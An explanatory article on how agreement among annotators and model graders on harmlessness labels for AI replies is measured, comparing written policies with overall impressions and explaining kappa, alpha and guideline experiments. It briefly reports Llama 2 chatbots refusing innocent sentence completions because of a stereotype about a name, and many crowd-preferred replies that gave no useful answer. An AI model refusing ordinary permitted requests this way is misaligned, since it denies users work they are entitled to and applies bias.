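# Agreement on harmlessness labels: written policies compared with overall impressions

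## Two ways of asking whether a reply is harmful

A harmlessness label is a recorded judgment of whether a request, a reply or a whole conversation with an AI system is harmful. The rater may be a person (an annotator) or a language model (a grader). The label can be a yes or no, a score on a scale, or a choice of the worse of two replies. Companies that build AI assistants collect many such labels to train their systems and to find out how those systems behave.

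A company can ask raters whether they think a reply is harmful, with little or no guidance, which produces an overall-impression label. It can also write a policy and ask raters to apply it regardless of their own opinions, which produces a policy-based label.

### What the labels are for

In training, labels go into a reward model, a second model that scores the assistant's replies. Ouyang, Wu and colleagues (2022), in *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*, described how OpenAI did this for InstructGPT, a forerunner of ChatGPT. Annotators ranked between four and nine replies to the same prompt, so one ranking gave between 6 and 36 pairwise comparisons. The reward model reads a prompt x and a reply and puts out a single number r. For every pair in which an annotator preferred reply a to reply b, training reduces the quantity

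loss = −log σ( r(x, a) − r(x, b) )

where σ is the logistic function, which turns any number into a probability between 0 and 1. The gap between the two scores is therefore an estimate of the log odds that an annotator will prefer a. The assistant then goes through reinforcement learning, a process of trial and error that makes high-scoring replies more likely.

The score gap that minimizes the loss depends on how many raters agree. If 90 out of 100 prefer the same reply, the best gap is about 2.2. If 70 do, it is about 0.85, and if they split evenly, it is zero, so training doesn't favor either reply. The formula doesn't account for why raters agree, so 90 raters following a bad rule produce the same gap as 90 who are right.

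Developers also use labels to train safety classifiers, models that read requests or replies and flag the ones an operator wants to block. The category definitions for these classifiers can be quite short. For example, *No Free Lunch with Guardrails*, a 2025 paper on these classifiers, has an entry for non-violent crimes that covers content which "enables, encourages, or excuses" them, with burglary among the examples.

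The other large use of harmlessness labels is evaluation. In AILuminate, a safety benchmark from the industry consortium MLCommons, specialised evaluator models label the tested system's replies. MLCommons' *continuous prompt stewardship* (2026) acknowledges that these evaluators can struggle with prompts that are ambiguous, culturally nuanced or close to a risk boundary, and that benchmarks typically keep such items with noisy scores or quietly drop them. The way of asking whether a reply is harmful also matters most for borderline items.

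### A story about a theft

Suppose a user asks for a short crime story, and the assistant writes one that shows how a shoplifter gets the security tag off a coat before walking out of the store.

An annotator who is asked only "is this harmful?" must first decide whether fiction excuses the detail, and how much detail would be too much. The annotator must also decide whether a reader would learn anything they couldn't learn from television, whether the user might be a thief and not a writer, and whether that should matter. Even then, one stolen coat may seem too small a matter to count as harm. Two annotators with the same moral views can disagree on any of these points, and a yes-or-no answer doesn't show which one they disagreed on.

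Language models can be asked the same open question. *Parameter Efficient Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2024) includes a prompt that tells a model to "use your overall judgement" and reply YES or NO on whether a response is harmful. The prompt mentions aid to "a dangerous or illegal act" but gives no standard for what counts as aid.

Under a written policy, raters don't have to make most of these decisions themselves. OpenAI (2025), in its Model Spec, a public document on how its models should behave, rules out "detailed, actionable steps" for illicit activities. The only exception is limited work on text that the user has supplied, such as translation, so putting working instructions in a story does not make them acceptable. OpenAI also addresses shoplifting specifically. The assistant should refuse tips for getting away with it, but may tell a shopkeeper which methods to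 look out for, without instructions for carrying them out. The assistant should assume good intent when the user's intent is unclear, but if the user has announced a plan to steal, it should refuse even information that it would give to somebody else.

A rater applying these clauses only has to decide whether the coat scene amounts to usable instructions. The scene would pass if the tag came off in a single line, but not if a page explained the tools and the order of the steps.

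Other written policies could treat the story differently. The grader prompt in *Counterfactual Pairwise Augmentation Improves Small Pointwise LLM Judges* (2026) prohibits "guidance for any illegal activities", including theft, and sets no threshold of detail, so a strict reader could fail the story over a single sentence. The word "excuses" in the guardrail category might cover a story whose charming thief is never punished. Some policies have a separate clause for narratives that lets a character urge an accomplice to rob a bank, although the assistant may not urge a user to do so. Even if raters applied each policy with perfect consistency, the same story could receive different labels under different policies.

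The two ways of asking can also produce different answers from the same person. In *Who Should Set the Standards?*, Magdy, Mubarak and Salminen (2025) collected 448 Arabic posts that Facebook had deleted, most of them about the conflict between Israel and the Palestinians, and had ten annotators from Arab countries judge each one. The annotators first read a translated summary of Facebook's standards, divided into 24 sub-categories, and marked any that the post violated. They then said whether they personally thought the post should be removed, regardless of the guidelines. About 60% saw no violation, while 71% saw no need for removal, so some annotators found violations in posts they would have left up.

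### Descriptive and prescriptive annotation

Röttger, Vidgen and colleagues (2021) named the two approaches in *Two Contrasting Data Annotation Paradigms for Subjective NLP Tasks*. Descriptive annotation encourages annotators to record their own beliefs, so the resulting dataset works like a fine-grained survey. It suits a researcher who wants to know how views of hate speech differ across a population. Prescriptive annotation discourages personal views and has annotators apply one belief, which the guidelines spell out. It suits an engineer at a social media company who needs a model that enforces the company's content policy. They rank neither approach above the other, but they criticize datasets whose makers never chose between them, because labels in this "undesirable middle ground" neither capture the range of opinion nor apply a single standard.

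The choice between descriptive and prescriptive annotation changes what a disagreement means. In descriptive annotation, two people who label the theft story differently may both have reported their beliefs correctly, so agreement measures how subjective the task is. It cannot show whether the annotators did good work, because a sincere difference looks the same in the data as a careless click. In prescriptive annotation, a disagreement means either that somebody misapplied the guidelines or that the guidelines have a gap, so agreement is a useful but noisy measure of the dataset's quality.

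Labels are policy-based only if annotators are given the policy's criteria. Annotators who are asked "Does this post meet the criteria for hate speech?" without seeing any criteria must supply their own, even though the question sounds prescriptive. A one-line definition may add very little. In an experiment by Röttger and colleagues, annotators who had one agreed with each other no more than those who reported their personal feelings. With the theft story, the definition "Harmful content is content that helps people commit crimes" still leaves annotators to decide what counts as helping, which was the original difficulty.

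A reasonable test of whether a rater is applying a written policy is whether they can point to the clause that settles the case. Röttger and colleagues ask for clear instructions on how to decide between the labels, with explanations and examples. They also accept that no guidelines cover everything and that annotators use their own judgment where the guidelines don't apply. The difference between the two ways of asking is therefore partly one of degree, since a rater with a thin policy can end up relying on their own judgment nearly as much as a rater with no policy.

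### From overall preferences to written rules

Early work on training from human feedback relied on overall preferences. In *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2022), Bai, Jones and colleagues at Anthropic had crowdworkers (people who do paid piecework online) try to provoke bad behaviour from a model and pick the more harmful of two replies at each turn. The researchers deliberately let the crowdworkers judge by intuition what counted as harmful. They hoped that variety and the wisdom of the crowd would make their dataset as useful as a smaller, more heavily checked one.

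Anthropic's researchers later labelled some of the comparisons themselves and agreed with the crowdworkers about 63% of the time, compared with the 50% expected by chance. Bai and colleagues called this agreement poor. The sample was about 320 comparisons from a test set that covered both helpfulness and harm, and they suspected it was unlucky.

Ouyang and colleagues reported higher figures for the same period. The annotators who produced OpenAI's training data agreed with one another 72.6% of the time, and a separate group, who had not taken the same screening test, agreed 77.3% of the time. OpenAI's annotators had detailed written instructions, but the figures do not show that the instructions caused the higher agreement, because Bai and colleagues compared researchers with crowdworkers, Ouyang and colleagues compared annotators with each other, and the tasks differed. Neither study isolates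 agreement about harm. OpenAI's annotators ranked replies overall and put helpfulness first when they labelled training data.

Anthropic's data falls in the middle ground that Röttger and colleagues describe. The crowdworkers gave their own views, as in descriptive annotation, but the labels were then used to train a single model to apply a single standard. In *Beyond the Safety Bundle*, Chehbouni, Colaço Carr and colleagues (2024) examined what that standard contained. The crowdworkers' prompts ranged from a question about alphabet soup to violent crime, and theft was one of the ten main topics. The auditors read about 4,200 of the conversations that crowdworkers had preferred as less harmful. They judged 11.8% acceptable and 43.7% still harmful, and in the remaining 44.5% the model had failed to give a useful answer.

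The format partly explains this, because a crowdworker who sees two bad replies has to choose one. The audit therefore does not show that the crowdworkers judged poorly, but their choice of a reply as the less harmful of two is weak evidence that it is harmless.

At OpenAI, Ouyang and colleagues (2022) first asked annotators whether a reply was "potentially harmful", but dropped the question because answering it required too much speculation about how somebody would use the text. They replaced it with narrower questions, such as whether the reply denigrates a protected group or contains violent content. DeepMind took the idea of separate rules further that year with its chatbot Sparrow. In Anthropic's *Constitutional AI*, also from 2022, people still labelled replies for helpfulness, but a language model labelled them for harmlessness using a short list of written principles.

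By 2026 model graders were applying written rules on a much larger scale. *Introducing Model Spec Evals* (Guo and Wolfe, 2026) presented a test of 596 prompts covering 225 separate points in OpenAI's Model Spec. The grader, itself a language model, receives the whole Model Spec, the conversation and a short note on what compliance means in that case. It scores the reply from 1 to 7 five times, and a median of 6 or 7 counts as compliant. To check the notes, the researchers wrote sample replies, had people label them, and compared those labels with the grader's. When the labels differed, a reviewer checked whether the error was in the note, the grader's reading or the human label. Looking for an error in this way makes sense only in prescriptive annotation, where labels are meant to follow a set standard.

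OpenAI's *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026) argues that specific guidance "reduces variation across similar prompts". It also argues that detailed rules help with accountability, because if the only rule is to be helpful and safe, people have no boundary to debate and the model makes every decision. The essay grants that explicit rules will not capture everything that matters about a model's behaviour.

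Researchers still use overall impressions, and some recent work considers them alongside written rules. In August 2025 OpenAI compared people's rankings of replies with those of a model instructed to apply the Model Spec, and found roughly 80% agreement. Part of that agreement may come from the model's earlier training on human preferences rather than from the text of the policy. *CoVal* (Hitzig, Gordon and colleagues, 2026) starts with people's preferences instead of a written policy, and pairs them with explicit scoring criteria so that others can inspect the reasons behind a choice.

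In measurement theory, reliability is how far repeated or independent labelling gives the same result, and validity is how far the labels capture what they are meant to capture, here actual harmfulness. Labels that change with the rater cannot be very valid, but raters can also agree on a wrong label. For example, a policy that marked every story containing a theft as harmful would bring raters close to perfect agreement while mislabelling much detective fiction. Whether a written policy that raises reliability also raises validity is therefore a separate question.

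## How agreement is measured

Percentage agreement is the share of items on which two raters give the same label. If two annotators read 1,000 replies and label 800 of them the same way, their agreement is 80%. With three or more raters, researchers usually average the percentage across all pairs. Percentage agreement is easy to understand, and Artstein (2017) notes in *Inter-annotator Agreement*, a handbook chapter on labelling text, that researchers still report it more often than any other measure.

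However, some labels would match even if neither rater had read the text. Two raters who each flag 2% of replies at random (to flag is to label as harmful) will agree on about 96% of them, because both leave nearly everything alone. Chance-corrected measures subtract this expected agreement:

coefficient = (Ao − Ae) / (1 − Ae)

Ao is the observed agreement and Ae is the agreement that arbitrary labelling would produce. The numerator is the agreement achieved beyond chance, and the denominator is the maximum possible agreement beyond chance. The coefficient is 1 when raters agree perfectly, 0 when they agree no more than chance predicts, and negative when they agree less than that. For example, the 63% agreement between Anthropic's researchers and crowdworkers gives a coefficient of 0.13 / 0.50, or 0.26. The formula uses chance only to set the zero point and doesn't assume that anybody was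 guessing.

### Kappa and alpha

The three common coefficients differ mainly in how they estimate Ae.

Cohen's kappa measures agreement between two raters who both label every item, such as an annotator and a model grader. It uses each rater's own rate of flagging to calculate Ae, the agreement expected by chance. If one flags a share p of the items and the other a share q, then Ae = pq + (1 − p)(1 − q).

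Fleiss' kappa is for larger panels and requires every item to get the same number of labels. For each item, researchers calculate the share of rater pairs that agree. Five raters form ten pairs, so a 4–1 split gives six agreeing pairs (0.6) and a 3–2 split gives four (0.4). Ao is the average of these shares over all items. To get Ae, researchers pool all the labels. If a share p of them are "harmful", Ae = p² + (1 − p)².

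The two kappas can differ when one rater is stricter than the other. Suppose one rater flags 400 replies out of 1,000 and the other flags 200, all of them among the 400. They agree on 80%. Cohen's formula gives an Ae of 0.56 and a kappa of 0.55, while the pooled formula gives 0.58 and 0.52. If both had flagged 300, with 200 in common, agreement would still be 80% and both formulas would give a kappa of 0.52. Cohen's kappa is therefore slightly higher when one rater flags twice as often as the other than when both flag equally often. *Answering the Call for a Standard Reliability Measure for Coding Data* (Hayes and Krippendorff, 2007) objects that such a systematic difference is evidence of unreliability and shouldn't raise the score. Many papers write only "kappa", and Artstein asks authors to say which one they mean.

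Krippendorff's alpha works with disagreement instead:

alpha = 1 − Do / De

where Do is the observed disagreement and De is the disagreement expected by chance. Researchers can use it with any number of raters, with missing labels, and with scores as well as categories. On a numerical scale it weights each disagreement by the square of the distance, so on a seven-point harm scale a 6 against a 7 counts as 1 and a 1 against a 7 counts as 36. This choice can matter a lot. In an example from Hayes and Krippendorff, five people rated newspaper articles on a four-point scale. Alpha was 0.48 when the four points were treated as unrelated categories and 0.76 when they were treated as ranks, because most disagreements were only one step apart.

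For yes-or-no labels with none missing, alpha is almost the same as Fleiss' kappa but includes a correction for small samples. *Computing Krippendorff's Alpha-Reliability* (Krippendorff, 2011) gives an example in which two raters, Meg and Owen, label ten items 0 or 1 and match on six. The observed disagreement, Do, is 0.4. Of their 20 labels, 14 are 0 and six are 1, so the chance of drawing two different labels from the pool is 2 × 14 × 6 / (20 × 19), or 0.442. Alpha is 1 − 0.4 / 0.442, or 0.095, so although Meg and Owen agree on 60% of the items, their agreement is barely above chance. Fleiss' kappa, without the small-sample correction, is 0.048, but with 1,000 items the difference would be negligible.

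### One rater asked twice

Researchers can also compute all of these figures for a single rater who labels the same items twice, but the figures then measure stability, which is whether a rater repeats their own labels. Hayes and Krippendorff distinguish stability from reproducibility, which is whether different raters, working independently from the same instructions, produce the same labels, and from accuracy, which is whether the labels match a standard already known to be right. They consider reproducibility the strongest of the three that researchers can usually test, since a known standard seldom exists.

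A person asked twice may remember the first answer. A language model called again with no record of its first answer doesn't have that problem, but it can misinterpret a policy the same way every time. When OpenAI's grader scores a reply five times against the Model Spec, the spread of the scores shows how stable the grader is, not whether another grader or a person would interpret the policy the same way.

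Ibrahim, Akbulut and colleagues (2025), in *Multi-turn Evaluation of Anthropomorphic Behaviours in Large Language Models*, measured both. They had three language models judge whether chatbot messages showed human-like behaviours, such as claiming a personal history, and asked each model three times. A model's three answers were nearly always the same, so the researchers suggested that asking once would be enough in future. They thought the answers were consistent partly because most behaviours were absent from most messages. Human raters labelled a sample of the messages and agreed with one another between 56% and 96% of the time, depending on the behaviour. Alpha was at most 0.62.

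### When raters flag less

Suppose two raters label 1,000 replies under a broad policy. Each flags 300, and 200 of those are the same replies. Each has then flagged 100 that the other left alone, and neither has flagged the remaining 600. They agree on 200 + 600 = 800 replies, or 80%. Since each flags 30%, expected agreement is 0.3 × 0.3 + 0.7 × 0.7 = 0.58, and

kappa = (0.80 − 0.58) / (1 − 0.58) = 0.22 / 0.42 = 0.52

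The company then narrows the policy. On the same 1,000 replies each rater now flags 20, with 10 in common. They agree on 10 + 970 = 980 replies, or 98%. Expected agreement is 0.02 × 0.02 + 0.98 × 0.98 = 0.9608, and

kappa = (0.98 − 0.9608) / (1 − 0.9608) = 0.0192 / 0.0392 = 0.49

| | Broad policy | Narrow policy |
|---|---|---|
| Replies each rater flags | 300 | 20 |
| Flagged by both | 200 | 10 |
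| Flagged by only one | 200 | 20 |
| Flagged by neither | 600 | 970 |
| Percentage agreement | 80% | 98% |
| Cohen's kappa | 0.52 | 0.49 |
| Agreement on flagged replies | 67% | 50% |

Disagreements fall tenfold, from 200 to 20, but chance-corrected agreement does not improve. Two raters who flag only 20 replies each can disagree on at most 40, so they would agree on at least 96% of replies even if they never flagged the same one. Artstein describes a real task where this could happen. In a text of over 19,000 words and symbols, only about 200 belonged to passages that rename a gene. Two annotators who each marked 200, with no overlap, would still agree on 98% of the text.

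A policy that leads raters to flag fewer items therefore lowers raw disagreement, even if raters agree no better about which items are harmful. The same applies to disagreements per 1,000 conversations, which the technology company Cisco has used to report results for model graders. Anyone comparing two policies also needs the prevalence (the share of items labelled harmful) and the agreement on flagged items. The last row of the table gives the chance that a reply flagged by one rater was also flagged by the other, which is lower under the narrow policy.

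The small drop in kappa under the narrow policy is weak evidence of a real difference in agreement. Only 30 replies were flagged by at least one rater, so the estimate is rough. Its 95% confidence interval runs from about 0.3 to 0.7, compared with about 0.46 to 0.58 under the broad policy. Agreement might be higher or lower under the narrow policy, and finding out would take many more flagged replies.

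Switching to another coefficient doesn't remove the difficulty. *Evaluating medical AI under missing information* (Afrasyab, 2026), a study of medical chatbots, reports Gwet's AC1 beside kappa because most of the labels were "appropriate" and high prevalence lowers kappa. For yes-or-no labels, AC1 sets expected agreement at 2p(1 − p), where p is the pooled share of flags, so expected agreement shrinks as flags become rare. In the example above, AC1 is 0.66 for the broad policy and 0.98 for the narrow one, which would make the new policy look like a large improvement. Publishing the number of items flagged by both raters, only the first, only the second, and neither lets readers calculate any coefficient they prefer.

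Raw agreement and kappa can also differ widely in real data. *Epistemic Injustice in Language Models* (Stranisci, Pranav and colleagues, 2026) audited the filters that developers use to remove undesirable text before training a model. Two linguistics students read 500 sentences from the web and answered "Would you remove this document?" for each. They agreed on 85%, but Cohen's kappa was 0.46. Together, these figures imply that the agreement expected by chance was about 72%. If the students removed text at similar rates, each would have removed about 17% of the sentences, and a sentence removed by one would have had only about a 55% chance of being removed by the other.

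Percentage agreement can rank tasks in the wrong order. In the study by Ibrahim and colleagues, human raters agreed 96% of the time on whether a chatbot had referred explicitly to a relationship between a human and an AI, but alpha was only 0.10. They agreed less often, 87% of the time, on whether it had claimed a personal history, yet alpha was 0.62. For empathy, agreement was 56% and alpha was 0.11, so raters were about as close to chance as they were on relationship references, despite a 40-point difference in raw agreement.

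### Near-zero kappa with matching labels

Raters can agree on most items and still have a low kappa. In *Code as a Weapon*, Young and Moody (2026) assembled 6,675 prompts from eight collections used to test whether models will help with malicious software. Five language models labelled each prompt CODE if it asked for working software and KNOWLEDGE if it asked for information in words. The agreement statistics work the same way for these labels as for harmlessness labels.

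The RedCode collection has 160 prompts. All five graders chose CODE on 100 of them, and on the other 60 a single grader chose KNOWLEDGE. Observed agreement is therefore (100 × 1 + 60 × 0.6) / 160 = 0.85. Of the 800 labels, 740 are CODE and 60 are KNOWLEDGE, so expected agreement is 0.925² + 0.075² = 0.861. Fleiss' kappa is (0.85 − 0.861) / (1 − 0.861), or −0.08. On the MalwareBench collection, agreement was 98.9% and kappa was −0.006. One dissenting label on each of nine of its 320 prompts would produce both figures.

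Kappa can also be undefined. Young and Moody compared their majority labels with those of an earlier panel of five different models. On MalwareBench, both panels labelled every prompt CODE, so observed and expected agreement were both 100% and the formula became zero divided by zero.

Young and Moody treat kappa as uninformative when one label takes up more than 99% of a collection, and report average agreement instead. This is reasonable, since a kappa of −0.006 would badly mislead anyone who took it to mean that the graders disagreed. But high agreement doesn't show that the graders can tell the two kinds of prompt apart, because a collection with almost no KNOWLEDGE prompts can't test that ability. In RedCode, no two graders ever picked KNOWLEDGE for the same prompt, so their labels give no evidence that they were recognising a real difference. The evidence comes from the mixed collections,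 where kappa ranged from 0.66 to 0.91.

A safety team has this problem whenever it checks raters on ordinary traffic, where harmful conversations are rare. It can add more suspected cases to the sample, but kappa then measures agreement on the enriched sample rather than on ordinary traffic.

### Thresholds

Krippendorff usually recommends an alpha of at least 0.80 and says that values down to 0.667 support only tentative conclusions. Artstein reports that computational linguists have largely adopted the 0.8 standard.

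The other common scale comes from Landis and Koch (1977), in *The Measurement of Observer Agreement for Categorical Data*. They called kappa below 0 poor, 0 to 0.20 slight, 0.21 to 0.40 fair, 0.41 to 0.60 moderate, 0.61 to 0.80 substantial, and anything higher almost perfect. They chose these labels to discuss one example, in which two neurologists diagnosed multiple sclerosis, and called the divisions "clearly arbitrary". The statistician Douglas Altman later adapted the scale. According to *Assessing agreement using Cohen’s kappa*, his version replaces "substantial" with "good" and "slight" with "poor".

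The two conventions can label the same score differently. The alpha of 0.62 for claims of a personal history would be substantial on the Landis and Koch scale, but Ibrahim and colleagues follow the stricter convention and class everything under 0.67 as poor. Afrasyab calls the same kappa of 0.65 "only moderate" in his paper's summary and "substantial" in its results.

Neither set of cut-offs is based on the consequences of mistakes. A company that uses labels to decide which accounts to ban presumably needs better agreement than a researcher looking for a broad trend. The cut-offs also don't adjust for prevalence. If two raters each label 90% of harmful replies and 90% of harmless ones correctly, and their mistakes are independent, their kappa is 0.64 (substantial) when half the replies are harmful but 0.12 (slight) when 2% are.

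Sampling error can also determine whether a set of labels passes. In the newspaper example, Hayes and Krippendorff estimated from repeated random resamples that the true alpha was probably between 0.71 and 0.81. There was about a 95% chance that it was below 0.80 and about a 1% chance that it was below 0.70.

### Comparing two figures

Before comparing agreement figures from two studies, a reader should check that both used the same coefficient, items, sampling method, number of raters, set of labels, and treatment of "unsure".

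Agreement depends on which items are rated, because a high overall score can hide disagreement on the hard ones. Artstein describes four annotators who rated how coherent a computer character's replies were. Alpha was 0.79 overall and for replies that tried to answer the question, but only 0.10 for evasive replies, which made up about half of the total. The annotators could tell that evasive replies were generally less coherent than the others, but not reliably which evasive replies were more coherent. Similarly, raters could reach a high kappa on a set of prompts about cake recipes and nerve agents even if they disagreed on every borderline case.

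Researchers may also sample hard cases on purpose. Stranisci and colleagues included extra sentences on which the automated filters and safety classifiers disagreed, so their 85% is not an estimate for ordinary web text.

In RedCode, 62.5% of prompts had unanimous labels, the average pair of graders agreed 85% of the time, and a majority chose CODE on 100% of prompts. A paper could call any of these figures "agreement". Adding raters makes unanimity harder to reach but doesn't systematically lower the average agreement between pairs.

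Merging labels usually raises percentage agreement. The two neurologists in Landis and Koch chose between certain, probable, possible and doubtful multiple sclerosis, and gave the same diagnosis to 43% of the patients from Winnipeg. Merging certain with probable, and possible with doubtful, raises agreement to 74% and Cohen's kappa from 0.21 to 0.41. A study with labels for safe, borderline and harmful replies is therefore hard to compare with one that allows only yes or no.

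Researchers can keep "unsure" as a separate label, merge it with another label, or drop the item. Young and Moody found that their panel and the earlier one agreed on 94.5% of shared prompts when "ambiguous" counted as a third label, and on 97.6% when they left out prompts that either panel had found ambiguous. Stranisci and colleagues counted one safety classifier's "controversial" label as "unsafe" in their yes-or-no comparisons, which raises the share of items that classifier flags.

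One of Young and Moody's graders returned no label for 123 prompts because the service that hosted it blocked them under its content policy, and 115 of these came from a single collection of 520. Young and Moody left all 123 prompts out of the Fleiss' kappa calculation. With alpha, they could have kept the other four graders' labels. This could matter for harmlessness labels because the prompts most likely to be blocked are also the most likely to be harmful.

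## What definitions and guidelines do to agreement among people

### An experiment with three groups

Röttger and colleagues tested their two kinds of annotation in an experiment on hate speech. They recruited 60 crowdworkers in the UK, split them at random into three groups of 20, and had everyone label the same 200 Twitter posts as hateful or not.

The first group answered "Do you personally feel this post is hateful?" The second group answered "Does this post meet the criteria for hate speech?" and had instructions to disregard their personal feelings, along with a link to detailed guidelines. The third group answered the same question as the second but had only a short definition, under which a post is hate speech if it is abusive and targets a protected group or its members.

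| What annotators had | Percentage agreement | Fleiss' kappa |
|---|---|---|
| Their personal feelings | 73.9% | 0.20 |
| Detailed guidelines | 93.7% | 0.78 |
| A short definition | 72.5% | 0.15 |

Two annotators picked at random disagreed on about 6% of posts when they had the guidelines and on about 26% when they went by their feelings. The figures imply that chance agreement was similar, at about 71% with the guidelines and 67% without them, so rarer flagging under the guidelines doesn't explain the gap.

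The third group matters because the first two differ in more than the guidelines. A formal question about criteria implies that there is a correct answer, which alone might have made people label more alike, but the third group's result shows that it didn't. Posts that divided the first group also tended to divide the third, which suggests that people with a short definition mostly relied on their own views.

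The control is slightly imperfect because the third group's prompt left out the instruction to disregard personal feelings. That one sentence is unlikely to have raised kappa from 0.15 to 0.78 by itself, but it may have helped.

The posts were also unusually hard, because Röttger and colleagues chose only those on which three earlier annotators had split two to one. In an ordinary sample, people would already agree on many posts without guidelines, so the guidelines would have fewer disagreements to remove.

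### Twitter's own definition

A longer, official definition did no better in an earlier study. In 2016, Ross, Rist and colleagues collected German tweets about the refugee crisis and asked 56 people to judge 20 of them (*Measuring the Reliability of Hate Speech Annotations*, 2017). Twenty-five participants, chosen at random, saw Twitter's rule against hateful conduct at the start and again above every tweet. The other 31 saw no definition. Everyone said whether each tweet was hate speech and whether Twitter should ban it, and rated how offensive it was on a six-point scale.

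Krippendorff's alpha ranged from 0.18 to 0.29 across the two groups and three questions, and giving people the definition did not consistently raise it. With only 20 tweets, the study could have missed a small improvement, but probably not one as large as the guidelines produced in the later experiment.

The definition did make participants more willing to ban tweets. Those who saw it would have banned 32.6% of the tweets, compared with 17.6% for those who didn't. The group without the definition called 40.3% of the tweets hate speech but wanted fewer than half that many banned. The group with it gave different answers to the hate speech and banning questions in only 18 of 500 cases. Ross and colleagues concluded that these participants had partly aligned their opinions with the definition. The participants may instead have taken the question about banning to mean "does this break the rule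 above?"

The two groups largely agreed on which tweets were worst. The share of people calling a tweet hate speech in one group correlated at 0.895 with the share in the other. Within each group, people still disagreed about how bad a tweet had to be to count as hate speech, and the definition gave them little help. It prohibits directly attacking people because of their race or religion, for example, but leaves "attack" undefined. Ross and colleagues cite the phrase "the refugees will live off our money", which generalises and may be unfair but isn't clearly hate speech.

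Knowing the definitions didn't produce high agreement either. When six of the researchers labelled tweets themselves, in pairs, their alpha was 0.38. The researchers concluded that annotators need more detailed instructions with clear criteria.

### What longer guidelines add

Guidelines can improve on a definition by settling, one at a time, the decisions it leaves to the annotator. In the story about the stolen coat, the annotator must first decide what to label. Oesterling, Ren and colleagues (2026) point out in *Understanding Annotator Safety Policy with Interpretability* that annotators who see both a user's request and the assistant's reply may judge the whole exchange, even if the instructions ask only about the reply. A rule on scope specifies which text to judge and which topics the task covers.

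Rules that narrow what annotators label may raise agreement. In *A Resource for Enthymeme Detection in Controversial Political Discourse* (2026), annotators looked for arguments that leave a premise unstated. Agreement (alpha) rose from 0.018 to 0.454 over three practice sets, with the sharpest rise after a new rule limited the task to controversial content. This evidence is only suggestive, because the annotators were also gaining practice and the labels did not concern harm.

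The next decision is where to set the thresholds between levels of harm. *HarmPot* (2024) presents a scheme for rating how likely a social media post in India is to cause physical violence. A post scores 1 if it would lead to violence only in a few specific contexts, 2 if in most contexts, and 3 if in any. The guidelines give typical cases for each level, such as slurs for 1, justifying violence for 2 and explicit calls for violence for 3. Without these thresholds, two annotators could be equally worried by a post and still give it different scores.

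Guidelines can also list things that look harmful but don't count as harmful. In *Detecting Is Not Resolving* (2026), two annotators judged whether chatbot replies were dangerous. They had to treat discussion of a risk as safe unless the reply recommended the dangerous action or made it seem normal. Without this exclusion, one annotator might flag a reply for mentioning a lethal dose while another marks it safe because the mention is a warning. On the 45 replies that both labelled, Cohen's kappa was 0.66.

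Worked examples help when a rule is easy to state but hard to apply. In *From Representational Harms to Quality-of-Service Harms*, Chehbouni, Roshan and colleagues (2024) asked Meta's Llama 2 chatbots to complete innocent sentences such as "Mohammed got into the plane to". They labelled a refusal ordinary if the chatbot refused for lack of information, and harmful if it refused because the sentence might promote violence, since only a stereotype about the name could suggest violence. The two kinds of refusal can be equally polite and use nearly the same words, so annotators had a table of examples for each label.

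Finally, annotators need to know what to do when two rules conflict. Zhang, Nyagwencha and colleagues (2026), in *ALTO*, had annotators label online abuse of women and gender minorities in Arabic, French and Swahili. The first guidelines didn't cover posts that insulted men with slurs for women, which use gendered language against people the project didn't set out to protect. After discussion, the team decided to label such posts as gendered but not as gender-based violence, unless the slurs were bad enough to distress women reading them. A policy covering the coat story needs a similar rule if one clause permits fiction and another prohibits instructions for theft.

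Oesterling and colleagues note that clarifying an ambiguous policy often means making a choice about values. Someone has to decide, for example, that a warning may mention a lethal dose, or that fiction doesn't excuse instructions. Annotators then agree partly because they no longer make that choice themselves.

### Before and after a revision

Most evidence on guidelines comes from projects that revise them as they go. *Guidelines for the Creation of an Annotated Corpus* (2026) describes the usual cycle. Experts label a sample, the project measures their agreement and revises the guidelines, and the same experts label again. Two rounds are usually enough. This is a sensible way to write guidelines, but it makes their effect hard to measure, because by the second round the experts have also had practice and have often discussed their disagreements.

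In the first round of the *HarmPot* project, three annotators labelled each of about 500 posts, and their agreement on the 0-to-3 scale was 0.25 (Krippendorff's alpha). The researchers then clarified the guidelines, merged some categories and added others. In the second round, agreement rose to 0.53.

Merging race, ethnicity and nationality probably didn't directly raise the agreement figure, because those labels record whom a post is about, and the figure measures agreement on how much harm the post could cause. Simpler identity labels may still have helped indirectly, since annotators scored the harm of each mention of an identity. The project made all its changes at once, so we can't tell from the figures how much of the gain came from clearer guidelines. After the second round, the researchers held focus groups, found most of the remaining disagreements reasonable, and decided not to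 push for more agreement.

The Llama 2 project is closer to harmlessness labelling because it concerns chatbot replies. Chehbouni and colleagues sorted 21,504 replies into six categories. Two people labelled each reply, and a third settled disagreements. The researchers wrote their guidelines partway through. For the smallest Llama 2 chatbot, annotators disagreed on around 8% of replies before the guidelines and around 3% afterwards. Assuming the mix of labels stayed the same, kappa rose from roughly 0.81 to 0.93.

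The annotators were the researchers themselves, and people who have argued over a rule and written it down already share an understanding of it. A new annotator reading the same text might not reach 3%. The percentage is also a poor measure of agreement about harm in particular. The researchers counted 159 disputes over whether a reply was a full, partial or failed answer, and 45 over whether a refusal was harmful. Those 45 are a lot, because only about 160 of that chatbot's replies ended up labelled as harmful refusals.

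More detailed guidelines don't always raise agreement. *CRADLE Bench* (2025), a test of whether models can recognise mental health crises, revised its guidelines over three rounds after disagreements were discussed with experts. It also more than doubled the number of labels, adding child abuse and a distinction based on when a crisis happened. Agreement on the full set of labels barely changed, from 0.763 to 0.758 on an index that compares the labels two people chose. Average Cohen's kappa for individual labels fell, and for several rare labels it was near or below zero. Annotators may have understood the revised guidelines but found the finer distinctions harder to make.

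### Training and discussion

Hou (2024), in *Mitigating Biases to Embrace Diversity*, made nearly the same comparison between personal judgment and written criteria. Two annotators who labelled 400 tweets as offensive or not, without criteria, had a kappa of 0.52. Two others who used a written scoring system had a kappa of 0.75. Under that system, a tweet is offensive only if it is aggressive and aimed at somebody, so swearing at one's own bad luck doesn't count.

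This looks like the same effect on a smaller scale, but the pairs also differed in other ways. The first pair was a marketing student and a linguistics student, and the second was two trained linguistics students. Any of these differences could have raised agreement. When one person from each pair was compared, the kappas were between 0.29 and 0.40, lower than within either pair. The criteria therefore seem to have changed which tweets people flagged as well as how consistently they flagged them.

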